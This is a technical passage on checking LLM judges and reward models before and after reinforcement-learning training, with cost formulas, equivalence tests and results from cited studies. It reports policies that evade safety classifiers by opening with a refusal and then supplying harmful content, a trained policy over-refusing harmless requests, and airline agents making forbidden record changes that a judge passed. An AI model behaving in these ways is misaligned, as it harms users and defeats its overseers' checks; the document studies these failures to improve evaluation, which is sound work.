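Checks before training can't cover responses the policy hasn't produced yet, so the developer can pause at a checkpoint, sample new responses and repeat the checks. Wang and colleagues did this at step 400 of a further experiment, in which they had raised or lowered the value of formatting. They found changes in the incentive that the forecast from the start of the run would have missed. When they had raised the value of formatting, the incentive had shrunk to 0.68 of its original value. When they had lowered it, the incentive had about doubled with a strong KL penalty and changed sign with a weaker one.

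A short trial run isn't a substitute. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the observed ranking of the six copies at step 25 was the reverse of their ranking at step 200, so a developer who stopped after 30 steps would have chosen wrongly. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking how far the policy has moved from its starting point, because the gap between reward and quality grew with that distance late in training. That finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and in a later test quality did not fall with distance.

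New labels at a checkpoint can also improve the scorer. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels for pairs from the planner's own attempts, the average return under hard search in the drawer task rose from 504 to 834. With only 100 pairs, a rule for choosing how hard to search kept 86–94% of the imitating policy's return in two tasks. But 100 pairs give only a rough estimate of the scorer's correlation with quality. If the scorer orders 60 of them correctly, the formula above gives a correlation of 0.31, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.58.

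A repeated check can measure only changes that have already happened, and it misses whatever the person supplying the labels misses. Bakshi and Bose set the rule using comparisons from the person whose labels had trained the scorer. The rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. When they used the other author's comparisons, the rule led to very little searching, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs.

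## Running the checks in order, and what to do when one fails

Each of these checks catches some faults and misses others, so a developer needs several of them before paying for a training run. It makes sense to run the cheapest first and stop at the first failure. For example, a scorer with its sign reversed would fail the later checks too, but a developer can find that error in ten minutes, before paying for human labels.

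### Five checks and their stopping points

| Check | Main cost | Result that stops the process |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing and score direction | A few minutes | Unreadable outputs enter the data as scores, or clearly bad responses outscore clearly good ones |
| Spread on existing responses | A few thousand scores | Too few groups have unequal scores for the planned run, or the differences are no larger than the judge's noise |
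| Known differences | Several hours of writing or collecting test responses | The scorer doesn't detect the smallest fault that matters |
| Human labels | Hundreds of labels | The attenuation factor is too small for the planned comparison, or the error rates may differ too much between policies |
| Short training run | A fraction of the full run | The training score rises while an independent measure stays flat or gets worse |

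Direction errors are easy to make because scorers follow different conventions. A cost model gives higher scores to more harmful responses, so using one as a reward without changing the sign would train the policy to produce harmful responses. Ten pairs, each matching an obviously good response with an obviously bad one, are enough for this check, since random guessing would order nine or more correctly only about 1% of the time. Guessing gets about half the pairs right, so an accuracy near zero suggests a technical fault rather than a weak scorer. When Girrbach and colleagues tried to read grade probabilities from Prometheus, its accuracy was 0.00 on all ten of their benchmarks because the model didn't follow the prompt.

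If an earlier evaluation saved responses from the starting policy, the spread check only requires scoring them. The known-difference test comes next because someone has to prepare the material, but a small set is enough for a first attempt. Human labels usually cost more than everything before them. If a public dataset has suitable labels, the developer can use those earlier for a rough check and pay for labels on the policy's own responses only if the scorer passes.

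Failing a short training run can be reason to stop, but passing one doesn't show that the scorer is good enough, because early rankings can reverse, as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The independent measure should come from people or from a scorer that played no part in training.

### Deriving the threshold

No tie rate or agreement figure separates adequate scorers from inadequate ones in every project. The developer has to start from the smallest difference that would change a decision. Call that difference $\delta$, and suppose that the budget allows for $n$ responses from each policy. A judge with attenuation factor $J$ reports a gap of $J\delta$. Putting this into the earlier formula for sample size gives the smallest factor that will do:

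$$J\;\ge\;\frac{2.8}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the rates at which the judge flags each policy's responses, and 2.8 is the square root of the earlier constant, 7.85. The flag rates depend on $J$, so solving for it takes a few rounds of trial and error. For a judge with a specificity of 0.95, the minimum factors are:

| True harm rates to tell apart | 1,000 responses per policy | 2,000 per policy | 5,000 per policy |
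|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 15% and 10% | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The judge in the running example has a factor of 0.35, so it is adequate in three of these six cases. But the developer will have only an estimate of that factor, and should compare the low end of the estimate with the threshold. With 92 labelled harmful responses, the estimate ranges from about 0.25 to 0.45. At the low end, the judge is inadequate for comparing 15% with 10%, even with 5,000 responses, and borderline for comparing 20% with 10% with 2,000 responses.

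The developer also needs to limit how much the judge's error rates differ between policies, because scoring more responses doesn't reduce the bias this difference causes. When the true rates are 15% for policy A and 10% for policy B, this judge's scores should show a gap of 1.75 percentage points. If the judge wrongly flagged 7% of policy B's harmless responses but only 5% of policy A's, that gap would vanish. To estimate the difference in false alarm rates to within 2 points, the developer would need about 900 labelled harmless responses from each policy. If that is too expensive, the planned comparison can't support a conclusion about a 5-point difference, however many responses the judge scores.

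A training reward needs to distinguish between responses to the same prompt. To test this, the developer can plant the smallest fault that training should correct in a response, and compare the average drop in score with the standard deviation of repeated scores for one response. If the two are equal and the noise is roughly normal, the judge ranks the better response first about 76% of the time. If the drop is only a quarter of the standard deviation, this falls to 57%. In a GRPO group of two, the better response's average advantage would be 0.52 in the first case and 0.14 in the second, so the noisier judge would need nearly four times as many groups to give the better responses the same total advantage. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many groups the run can include.

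### What the checks are worth

Suppose a training run costs \$20,000 and there is a 20% chance that the scorer is too weak for the run to be useful. The checks catch a weak scorer 70% of the time. They also reject an adequate scorer 10% of the time, and each false alarm costs \$2,000 in delay and needless repairs. The checks then save an average of 0.20 × 0.70 × \$20,000 = \$2,800 and waste 0.80 × 0.10 × \$2,000 = \$160, so a developer should be willing to spend up to \$2,640 on them.

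In general, if $q$ is the chance that the scorer is too weak, $d$ the chance of catching it, $f$ the false-alarm rate, $C$ the cost of the run and $F$ the cost of a false alarm, the checks are worth up to

$$V=q\,d\,C-(1-q)\,f\,F$$

The result depends most on $q$, which the developer can only guess. If $q$ is 5% instead of 20%, the checks are worth \$510, and below about 1.4% they lose money even if they are free to run. The formula also assumes that a run with a weak scorer is a total loss. If the run kept half its value, the checks would be worth \$1,240. But the \$20,000 covers only the wasted run. A developer who believed the null result might abandon a good method or release a harmful policy, and either mistake could cost far more.

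With these figures, a scorer that fails has a 64% chance of being too weak, so a developer should look for the cause before replacing it. A scorer that passes still has about an 8% chance of being too weak.

Each check should also save more than it costs, beyond what the earlier checks already save. Suppose the cheap checks alone would catch half of the weak scorers and reject 5% of the adequate ones, and adding human labels raises these figures to 70% and 10%. The labels then save another \$800 but add \$80 in false alarms, so they are worth up to \$720. At \$1 per label, with two people labelling each response, a random sample of 920 responses would cost \$1,840, which is too much. The targeted sample of 254 described earlier would cost \$508 and estimate sensitivity about as precisely.

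### A protocol for safety judges

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) applied a similar sequence of checks to real training runs. Their main judge, Jev, is a commercial model that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text. They asked it whether a response meaningfully helps to cause harm. Jev is sold by TypeSafe. Lee and colleagues work at KT, a South Korean telecommunications company, and at two universities, and the paper discloses no tie to TypeSafe.

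A common way to save money with such a judge is to accept its verdict when it is confident and to send the uncertain cases to a stronger model. The danger in this arrangement is a confident miss, a harmful response that the judge passes with high confidence, because the stronger model never sees it. The protocol looks for confident misses in four stages:

1. Before training, fix the wording of the question and choose the lowest confidence threshold at which the judge's confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses. For Jev this was 0.93.
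2. Offline, run the judge on human-labelled responses to find out which kinds of error it makes.
3. Train a policy with the reward and measure the passed-harm rate, which is the number of confident misses as a share of all responses to harmful prompts. A significant fall is a pass and a significant rise is a failure. Anything else goes to the fourth stage.
4. Have two people label a sample of responses from the end of training.

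Lee and colleagues fixed only the first rule in advance and drew the rest from their results, so the study illustrates the protocol but doesn't test how well it works.

In the offline stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have cut the confident misses to 1.9%, but would have sent 63% of all responses to the second model.

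These checks could not show that the form of the reward would matter. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two rewards from the same judge. One was simply the probability that the response was harmless. The other was binary, and gave 1 if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Both rewards had the same offline record, but they led to different results in training:

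| Reward (two runs each) | Passed-harm rate, first 50 steps | Passed-harm rate, steps 150–299 | Successful HarmBench attacks after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.48%, 1.74% | 0.54%, 1.30% | 4.0%, 15.3% |
| Binary | 2.41%, 2.00% | 3.93%, 3.74% | 16.3%, 16.7% |

HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, and 28.7% of its attacks succeeded against the original model. A developer who looked only at HarmBench would have accepted the binary reward, even though harm that Jev confidently passed had increased.

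The choice of statistic also matters. In the first run with the probability reward, every kind of harm fell, but confident misses fell more slowly than other harmful responses, so their share of all harmful responses rose from 14.3% to 18.1%. A developer who tracked only that share would have rejected the reward.

A check on spread might have given some warning about the binary reward. Over all of training, it gave all eight responses the same score in 92% of groups on harmful prompts, compared with 70–75% for the probability reward. But a rule that rejected any scorer with identical scores in more than half of its groups would also have rejected the probability reward, which was the better of the two.

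The human audit casts some doubt on the measurements of passed harm, which relied on labels from other models, chiefly Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier. The two annotators examined 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. By the final label, only 13.3% were harmful (95% interval 5.0–23.3%), so Qwen3Guard's labels greatly overstated how often Jev confidently passed harmful responses. The audit also covered only two runs, both with the probability reward, so no human labels confirm that harm increased under the binary reward.

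The audit is uncertain because the annotators agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.21, and where they disagreed the final label followed one designated annotator. The audit marked ten of the confidently passed responses as harmful. The second judge, gpt-4o-mini, flagged none of the ten, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each flagged only the same one. This could mean that language models share a serious blind spot. But the two annotators didn't agree that any of the ten was harmful, so the judges may have been right in some cases.

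In another pair of runs, Lee and colleagues used WildGuard, a different open classifier, as the reward. Passed harm barely changed when measured with Qwen3Guard, but it rose in both runs when measured with a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b. The rise was significant in only one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Nobody checked them by hand, but the pattern is easy to imitate, and a developer could add similar responses to the known-difference test before training.

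### Scoring the responses together

Once a check has failed, the right repair depends on the cause.

| Failure | Repair | What the repair cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable or reversed scores | Correct the output format or the sign | Improve the judge's decisions |
| Unequal responses to a prompt all get top marks | Score them together | Show whether the whole group is good or bad |
| Rounding creates ties | Use the judge's internal probabilities | Recover a distinction that the judge never made |
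| Grades pile up at one value | Change the scale | Add information |
| Some rubric criteria no longer vary | Reduce their weight | Help when no criterion varies |
| The judge misses the relevant property | Replace or retrain it | Guarantee that the new judge has no blind spot |

Of the repairs for saturation, scoring responses together has the most direct evidence. When Yang and colleagues showed judges all the candidate translations of a sentence at once, the judges gave fewer top marks and ranked the translations better. Across five test sets with human ratings, average ranking accuracy rose from 57% to 66% for Gemini and from 53% to 65% for DeepSeek. Gemini's gain on the set of difficult sentences was much larger, at 38 points.

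Yang and colleagues also tested the repair in training. They built two judges from the same 7-billion-parameter model, one that graded translations singly and one that ranked them in groups, and trained a translation policy with each. The single-response judge's rewards soon approached the maximum, but its policy tended to write English when the task called for another language. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, scored translations from English into seven European languages out of 100. The starting policy averaged 65.7, the policy trained with the single-response judge 8.2, and the policy trained with the group judge 83.9.

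That contrast makes single grading look worse than it is. Yang and colleagues trained another policy with BLEURT, an older metric that scores each translation by comparing it with a human one, and that policy reached 82.0. Comparing each output with a human translation seems to have worked nearly as well as comparing it with a group of alternatives. So when a task has good reference answers, giving the judge a reference may be a simpler fix.

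Comparing responses within a group shows which are better, but not how good any of them is. The best of four bad translations can get a high score, and the least harmful of four harmful responses would look good beside the others. This matters little in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, but it makes the scores unsuitable for measuring how good a policy is. When Yang and colleagues compared finished systems, they went back to grading translations one at a time, with a reference. They also warn that their judge may rank less accurately in groups much larger than those it was trained on, which had at most four candidates.

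### Finer scores from the same judge

If scores tie because the judge has to name a whole number, its internal probabilities may contain a finer order. Girrbach and colleagues tested this on responses by 22 language models to each of 1,000 prompts, which resembles the ranking that GRPO needs. They compared each judge's order with one produced by GPT-5-Mini:

| Judge | Rank correlation, stated grade (1–10) | Rank correlation, probability-weighted grade |
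|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selene-1 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The method improved three of these judges but ruined the fourth, Qwen3 14B, whose weighted grades pointed slightly in the wrong direction. A classifier on Qwen3 14B's internal activations reached 0.46, so the model contained the information. A developer who changes how to read a judge's output should therefore repeat the check on score direction.

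Girrbach and colleagues didn't train policies with these scores, and their reference order came from a model. Lee and colleagues' comparison of two rewards comes closer to a test in training, and it favours the probability over the verdict. But they did only two runs per reward, and the difference in final HarmBench results is clear in just one of them. The method also needs access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers.

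Changing the numerical scale is easier, but it can make scores look less saturated without making them more informative. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on 13 scales, with the same instructions and criteria. On a scale of 0 to 5, it gave the maximum to 78.9% of 2,284 responses. On a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0, its most common score, to 58.5% of them. That score converts to 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, so most of the responses seem to have room for improvement, but their scores are still clustered at one value, a round number just below the maximum.

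The same effect distorts averages. On Arena-Hard, the average converted score for identical responses was 97.4 on the 0-to-5 scale and 89.9 on a 0.74-to-1.48 scale. A developer who changed the scale between two policies could easily mistake this for a difference in quality. Kim and colleagues found that the scales agreed better when the judge was told to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent response. For mathematics problems on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale, the share of scores that differed from the 0-to-5 result by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. The judge then gave the maximum to 95.4% of the responses, so the instruction made the scores more consistent by concentrating them at the maximum again.

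A finer scale helps only a judge that can already make finer distinctions. When Girrbach and colleagues changed the scale from 1–5 to 1–10, correctly ordered pairs increased more than wrongly ordered ones for seven of their 12 judges, but wrongly ordered pairs increased more for the other five, including the 70-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A developer should accept a new scale only if it orders more of the known-difference pairs correctly, not just because it produces fewer ties or a lower average.

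### Reweighting saturated criteria

When a policy has satisfied the easy criteria in a rubric, small differences on those criteria can still outweigh a failure on a hard one. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, address this by changing the weights for each group of responses. They first estimate the saturation $P^{(k)}$ of each criterion $k$. This is the average score on that criterion as a share of the maximum, with somewhat more weight on the responses that have the highest total reward. They then set

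$$w^{(k)}_{\rm new}\;\propto\;w^{(k)}_{\rm old}\,\big(1-P^{(k)}+\epsilon\big)^{\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\gamma=2$ in the main experiments, and rescale the weights so that their total stays the same.

Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to fluency and to following the user's main instruction. One response scores 10 for fluency and 4.6 for the instruction, and another scores 9 and 5.4. The first has the higher average, 7.3 against 7.2. The saturation is about 0.95 for fluency and 0.5 for the instruction, so the new weights are roughly 1% and 99%. With these weights, the second response has the higher average, 5.4 against 4.7.

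Huang and colleagues trained three Qwen models with this method and tested them on six benchmarks, keeping the judge and the rubrics unchanged. The average score was 1.38 to 2.50 points higher than with the best fixed weights. They report an improvement in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, but this counts the better of two versions of their method. Compared with the fixed weights each version started from, the new weights scored higher in 35 of 36 cases. The gains are small and the main results have no error bars, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance.

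The method can only shift weight towards criteria that responses don't yet fully satisfy. If every response fully satisfies every criterion, changing the weights leaves the scores tied, and the developer needs a new rubric. A criterion may also have low scores because the judge applies it wrongly, and the formula would then give most of the weight to a misjudged criterion.

A developer who uses this method should probably keep safety criteria outside the reweighting, because policies usually satisfy them and the method would therefore give them little weight. If "gives no dangerous advice" had a saturation of 0.95 in the two-criterion example, its weight would fall to about 1%. A response that went from full marks to zero on it would lose about 0.1 points out of 10, instead of 5 under equal weights.

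### When the judge is blind

None of these methods helps a judge that misses the relevant property altogether. Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model doesn't help either if the first judge is confident when it is wrong. In Lee and colleagues' audit, gpt-4o-mini caught 7 of the 9 harmful responses that Jev was uncertain about, but it also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. When they used this arrangement to train Llama, the policy refused many more harmless requests that looked dangerous. On one test of such requests, it refused 49.7% and 39.3% in the two runs, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% when trained with Jev's probability alone.

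The developer therefore has to replace or retrain the judge. A replacement may miss the same responses. Two other safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of Jev's 30 confident misses. If its errors were independent of Jev's, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed only about 3. A larger model isn't reliably better. In Kim and colleagues' test of how well judges separate correct from incorrect answers, the AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.888 between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama-3.1, but only from 0.875 to 0.879 between the 4-billion and 27-billion versions of Gemma-3. The most useful test of a candidate is to run it on the responses the old judge missed, mixed with harmless ones so that a judge that flags everything fails.

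Sometimes the judge adequately measures what it was built to measure, but the developer needs a second scorer for something else. Jev's probability of harm doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama on that probability and on a penalty for refusing harmless requests, its answers to ordinary instructions beat the original model's in only 23% and 34% of comparisons. After they added a helpfulness score for the harmless prompts, the win rates rose to 59% and 53%. The addition also helped Qwen2.5, but the trained model's answers still lost to the original's more often than they won.

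Retraining requires labelled examples of what the judge misses. These should come from the policy's own responses, since Razin and colleagues' reward models ranked a policy's responses more accurately after training on responses from that policy. The developer can reuse labels from the failed check as training data, but then needs new ones to test the result. A sample of only the responses the judge flagged would be useless because it leaves out the misses.

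A repaired judge has to go through all the checks again, as a new judge would. The same applies when a provider updates its model. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 responses with a new version of Jev for \$0.14 and found 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old version. Their rule for choosing the confidence threshold would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 calibration responses. They kept the old threshold, which still met the 95% standard, to avoid loosening the check because of noise.

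Repeated attempts also make a weak scorer more likely to pass by luck. In the cost example, the checks miss a weak scorer 30% of the time. If a developer tries three repairs and none works, there is a 66% chance that at least one repaired scorer will pass, assuming the checks err independently each time. A final test with the same 30% miss rate, run on labelled responses not used to choose the repair, would reduce this to about 20%.

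## Interpreting a null result after training

Suppose the developer has trained policies A and B by different methods and scores 500 responses from each with the judge from the running example. The observed gap is again 3.5 percentage points (12.0% against 8.5%), with a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 7.3. Because the interval includes zero, the developer might report that the methods work equally well, even though policy A is actually harmful twice as often as policy B.

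### Four explanations of a null

The policies may be equally good, the sample may be too small, or the scorer may have compressed the difference. It is also possible that training barely changed the policies. They would then be equally good too, but the result would say little about what the methods can do when training works. Different observations separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Outputs and KL divergence from the starting policy | Blind human comparison | Second scorer on the same responses |
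|---|---|---|---|
| The policies are equally good | Clearly changed | No difference, with a narrow interval | No difference, although it detects known differences |
| The sample was too small | Clearly changed | A difference, once people have judged enough responses | Often no clear difference, with a wide interval |
| The scorer compressed the difference | Clearly changed | A difference, often on the same responses | A difference, unless it has the same blind spot |
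| Training barely changed the policies | Almost unchanged | No difference | No difference |

A null result can also have more than one of these causes. In the example, both the judge and the sample size contributed. With 500 responses per policy, the judge had about a 45% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,175, it would have had an 80% chance. A perfect judge would have detected the difference with the original 500, with an interval of about 5.6 to 14.4 points.

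The human comparison is the most informative of these observations because it doesn't depend on any scorer. About 200 randomly chosen responses from each policy, labelled by people who don't know which policy produced them, would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Checking whether the policies changed needs no labels, so it makes sense to do that first.

### Whether training changed the policies

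Sometimes the scores show whether training changed the policy. The nine policies on the plateau in Malik and colleagues' experiment all scored at least 5 points above their starting policy, so training had clearly changed them. When scores haven't moved, the developer can estimate the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. The simplest method is to sample responses from the trained policy $\pi$ and average $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\big)$. As Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, this average is correct in expectation but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence cannot.

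Their alternative uses the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At each position in each sampled response, the developer calculates the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, then adds up the positions and averages over the $M$ responses:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x,y^{(m)}_{<n})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\,|\,x,y^{(m)}_{<n})\Big)$$

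Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate is also correct in expectation and never has a higher variance than the simple one.

A very small divergence can rule out a large change in behaviour. By Pinsker's inequality, the rate of any behaviour can differ between two policies by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, with KL measured in natural-log units. If the divergence is 0.005, training changed the rate of harm by at most 5 percentage points. If it is 2 or more, the limit is at least 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. A large divergence doesn't show that harm changed, since the policy may only have shifted in tone. The developer should also compare policies A and B directly, because both may have moved a long way in the same direction.

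A developer without access to the models' probabilities can still compare their outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. If two models have the same distribution, responses from different models should match about as often as responses from the same model. If they match less often, the developer can check whether the difference could be chance by shuffling the responses' model labels and recalculating the statistic many times. In the paper's experiments, this test detected fine-tuning of a Llama model more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even on prompts unlike the training data.

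A test this sensitive should nearly always find some change after a full training run, but it doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement. If it finds no change, the developer should first check for a technical fault, such as loading the starting policy instead of the trained one.

The way the developer samples responses can also hide a change. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested two trained policies on 200 held-out problems. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, accuracy rose by only 0.4 and 3.5 points after training, and both intervals included zero. The paper ran no equivalence test, so this result doesn't rule out small gains. At temperature 1, where the model chooses tokens in proportion to their probabilities, training raised accuracy by 13 and 23 points.

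### Correcting the observed rates

If the policies did change, the next step is to find out which true differences are compatible with the scores. The observed rate is $p=(1-\mathrm{Sp})+(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)\,\theta$, as derived earlier. Solving for the true rate $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+\widehat{\mathrm{Sp}}-1}{\widehat{\mathrm{Se}}+\widehat{\mathrm{Sp}}-1}$$

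For policy A this is (0.120 − 0.05) / 0.35 = 20%, and for policy B it is (0.085 − 0.05) / 0.35 = 10%. The estimate is negative when the judge flags a smaller share of responses than its false-alarm rate. This may happen by chance, or because the judge raises fewer false alarms on the policy's responses than on the labelled responses.

The correction also has to allow for error in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. If $m_1$ is the number of labelled harmful responses, $m_0$ the number of labelled harmless ones, $n$ the number of responses scored by the judge, and $J=\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$, the variance for one policy is approximately

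$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}\right]$$

The first term shrinks as the judge scores more responses, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. In their simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 labels, this adjusted interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

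These are the results for the running example with the earlier label budget of 920 random responses from policy B or 460 from policy A.

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 3.5 | −0.3 to 7.3 |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 10 | −0.7 to 20.7 |
| Corrected, error rates from 920 labels on policy B, applied to both | 10 | −1.1 to 21.1 |
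| Corrected, error rates from separate labels on each policy | 10 | −4.0 to 24.0 |
| Perfect judge on the same 500 responses per policy | 10 | 5.6 to 14.4 |
| The 460 and 920 human labels alone, without the judge | 10 | 5.9 to 14.1 |

Correcting for the scorer's errors restores the size of the effect but not the lost precision. If the scorer's error rates are known and are the same for both policies, an interval for the difference that included zero before the correction will still include zero afterward.

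With this judge, the developer would do better to use the human labels directly. Labels for 1,380 responses from the two policies show a clear difference on their own, but not when the developer uses them only to correct the judge. Correcting a judge gives a more precise estimate than counting the labels only if the judge is much more accurate than this one. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

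Another estimator, PPI++, combines the labels with the judge's scores. It starts from the rate of harm in the labelled responses and adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's flag rates on the labelled and unlabelled responses. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is weaker. In the running example, even unlimited judge scores would improve the estimate only as much as 17–23% more labels would.

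Correcting both policies' scores with one policy's error rates saves labels, but it can give a worse result than no correction. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Gemma 3 led Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 points, but Mistral Large's scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates widened that deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval of −49.3 to −19.4. Separate error rates gave an interval of −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

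Fiedler recommends testing whether the judge's attenuation factor differs between the two models, but the corrected result can still be wrong when the test finds no difference. With Mistral Large as the judge in mathematics, the interval for the difference between the two factors included zero. Correction with shared error rates still turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9, with an interval that excluded zero. The test probably had too few labels to detect the unequal error rates.

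### Showing that a difference is small

To support a claim that two policies are equally safe, the developer needs an equivalence test. The developer first sets a margin, the largest true difference that would be unimportant, and then tests whether the data rule out larger differences in either direction. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

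A difference between two models can be statistically significant and still small enough to pass an equivalence test. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small model trained by reinforcement learning with GPT-4o mini, using people's ratings on a five-point scale. The average difference was 0.115 points, with a 90% interval of 0.002 to 0.229. The interval excludes zero but lies inside the declared margin of 0.25, so the paper treats the models as equivalent.

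When a scorer compresses differences, the developer has to shrink the margin by the same factor. With this judge, a true difference of 5 points would appear as 0.35 × 5 = 1.75 points. If 5 points is the largest acceptable difference, the observed 90% interval therefore has to lie within 1.75 points of zero. It runs from about 0.35 to 6.65, so the null result can't support the claim that the true difference is within 5 points. Even an observed gap of zero wouldn't have been enough, because with 500 responses per policy the interval extends about 3 points each way.

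An equivalence test can wrongly find two policies equally safe if its margin isn't shrunk to account for the weak scorer. If the true rates of harm are 20% and 10%, then with 5,000 responses per policy, the 90% interval for the observed difference would be about 2.5 to 4.5 points. That interval is inside a 5-point margin, so the test would declare the policies equivalent despite the 10-point difference in their true rates.

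If both policies actually gave harmful responses 10% of the time, the developer would need about 4,350 responses from each for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence with this judge. With perfect labels, it would need about 620 from each. These figures assume that the judge has the same error rates for both policies. A 2-point difference in false-alarm rates could shift the observed gap by 1.8 points, which is more than the margin.

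The choice of margin needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because its better and worse groups of models were 30–48 points apart. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. For a safety comparison, it would be better to base the margin on how much additional harm would change the decision to release a policy. A 5-point rise in dangerous answers may be unacceptable even if other models differ by 40 points.

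Published claims of equivalence often have no declared margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance. Similar totals can also hide many changes in individual answers. Two compressed versions of one model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.

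Singh calculates that showing those two versions are equivalent within 2 points would take 2,730 problems, which is probably too few. The formula is meant to give an 80% chance of success when there is no true difference, but its constant allows for failure on only one side of the margin, so the actual chance is about 60%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,800 problems.

### Scoring the stored responses again

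If the developer kept the responses, a second scorer can show whether the first one compressed a difference. Suppose a second judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and the same specificity of 0.95. On the same 1,000 responses, it would flag about 20.0% of policy A's and 12.5% of policy B's, and the interval for the gap would be about 3 to 12 points. Because the policies and the sample are unchanged, the first judge must largely explain the null, unless the second judge is biased against policy A.

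Even the code that extracts a model's answers can greatly change its measured accuracy. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's stored outputs, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

A judge's consistency doesn't show that it can detect a difference. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 episodes in which language models handled requests to an airline or a shop and could change customers' records. Im scored every episode in several ways. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, read the conversation and the record of the agent's actions. A simple rule checked only whether the agent changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise.

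| Comparison | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| The judge with itself, on a second run | 98.2% |
| The judge with the simple rule | 78.2% |
| The benchmark's scoring with the simple rule | 76.1% |
| The judge with the benchmark's scoring | 56.2% |

The judge was consistent mainly because it passed about 96% of the episodes. It failed only 78 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and passed 1,136 of the 1,153 that the benchmark passed. If the benchmark's scoring is correct, the judge's attenuation factor is about 0.06, so a 10-point improvement in an agent's success rate would show up as 0.6 points. Running the judge again would hardly help, since it would nearly always give the same verdict.

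The benchmark agreed with human labels more often than the judge did. Two annotators, Im and a colleague, labelled whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 of the episodes, without seeing any scorer's verdict. After weighting the sample to represent all the episodes, the benchmark agreed with them 82% of the time and the judge 58%. A scorer that passed every episode would have agreed with them 57% of the time. The annotators disagreed with each other on about 16% of these labels before discussing them, which is too little to explain the judge's poor result.

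The annotators also confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the airline's policy protected. The judge passed all 11, while the simple rule caught them all. The rule had an advantage, though, because it had access to the benchmark's information about which tasks called for a change.

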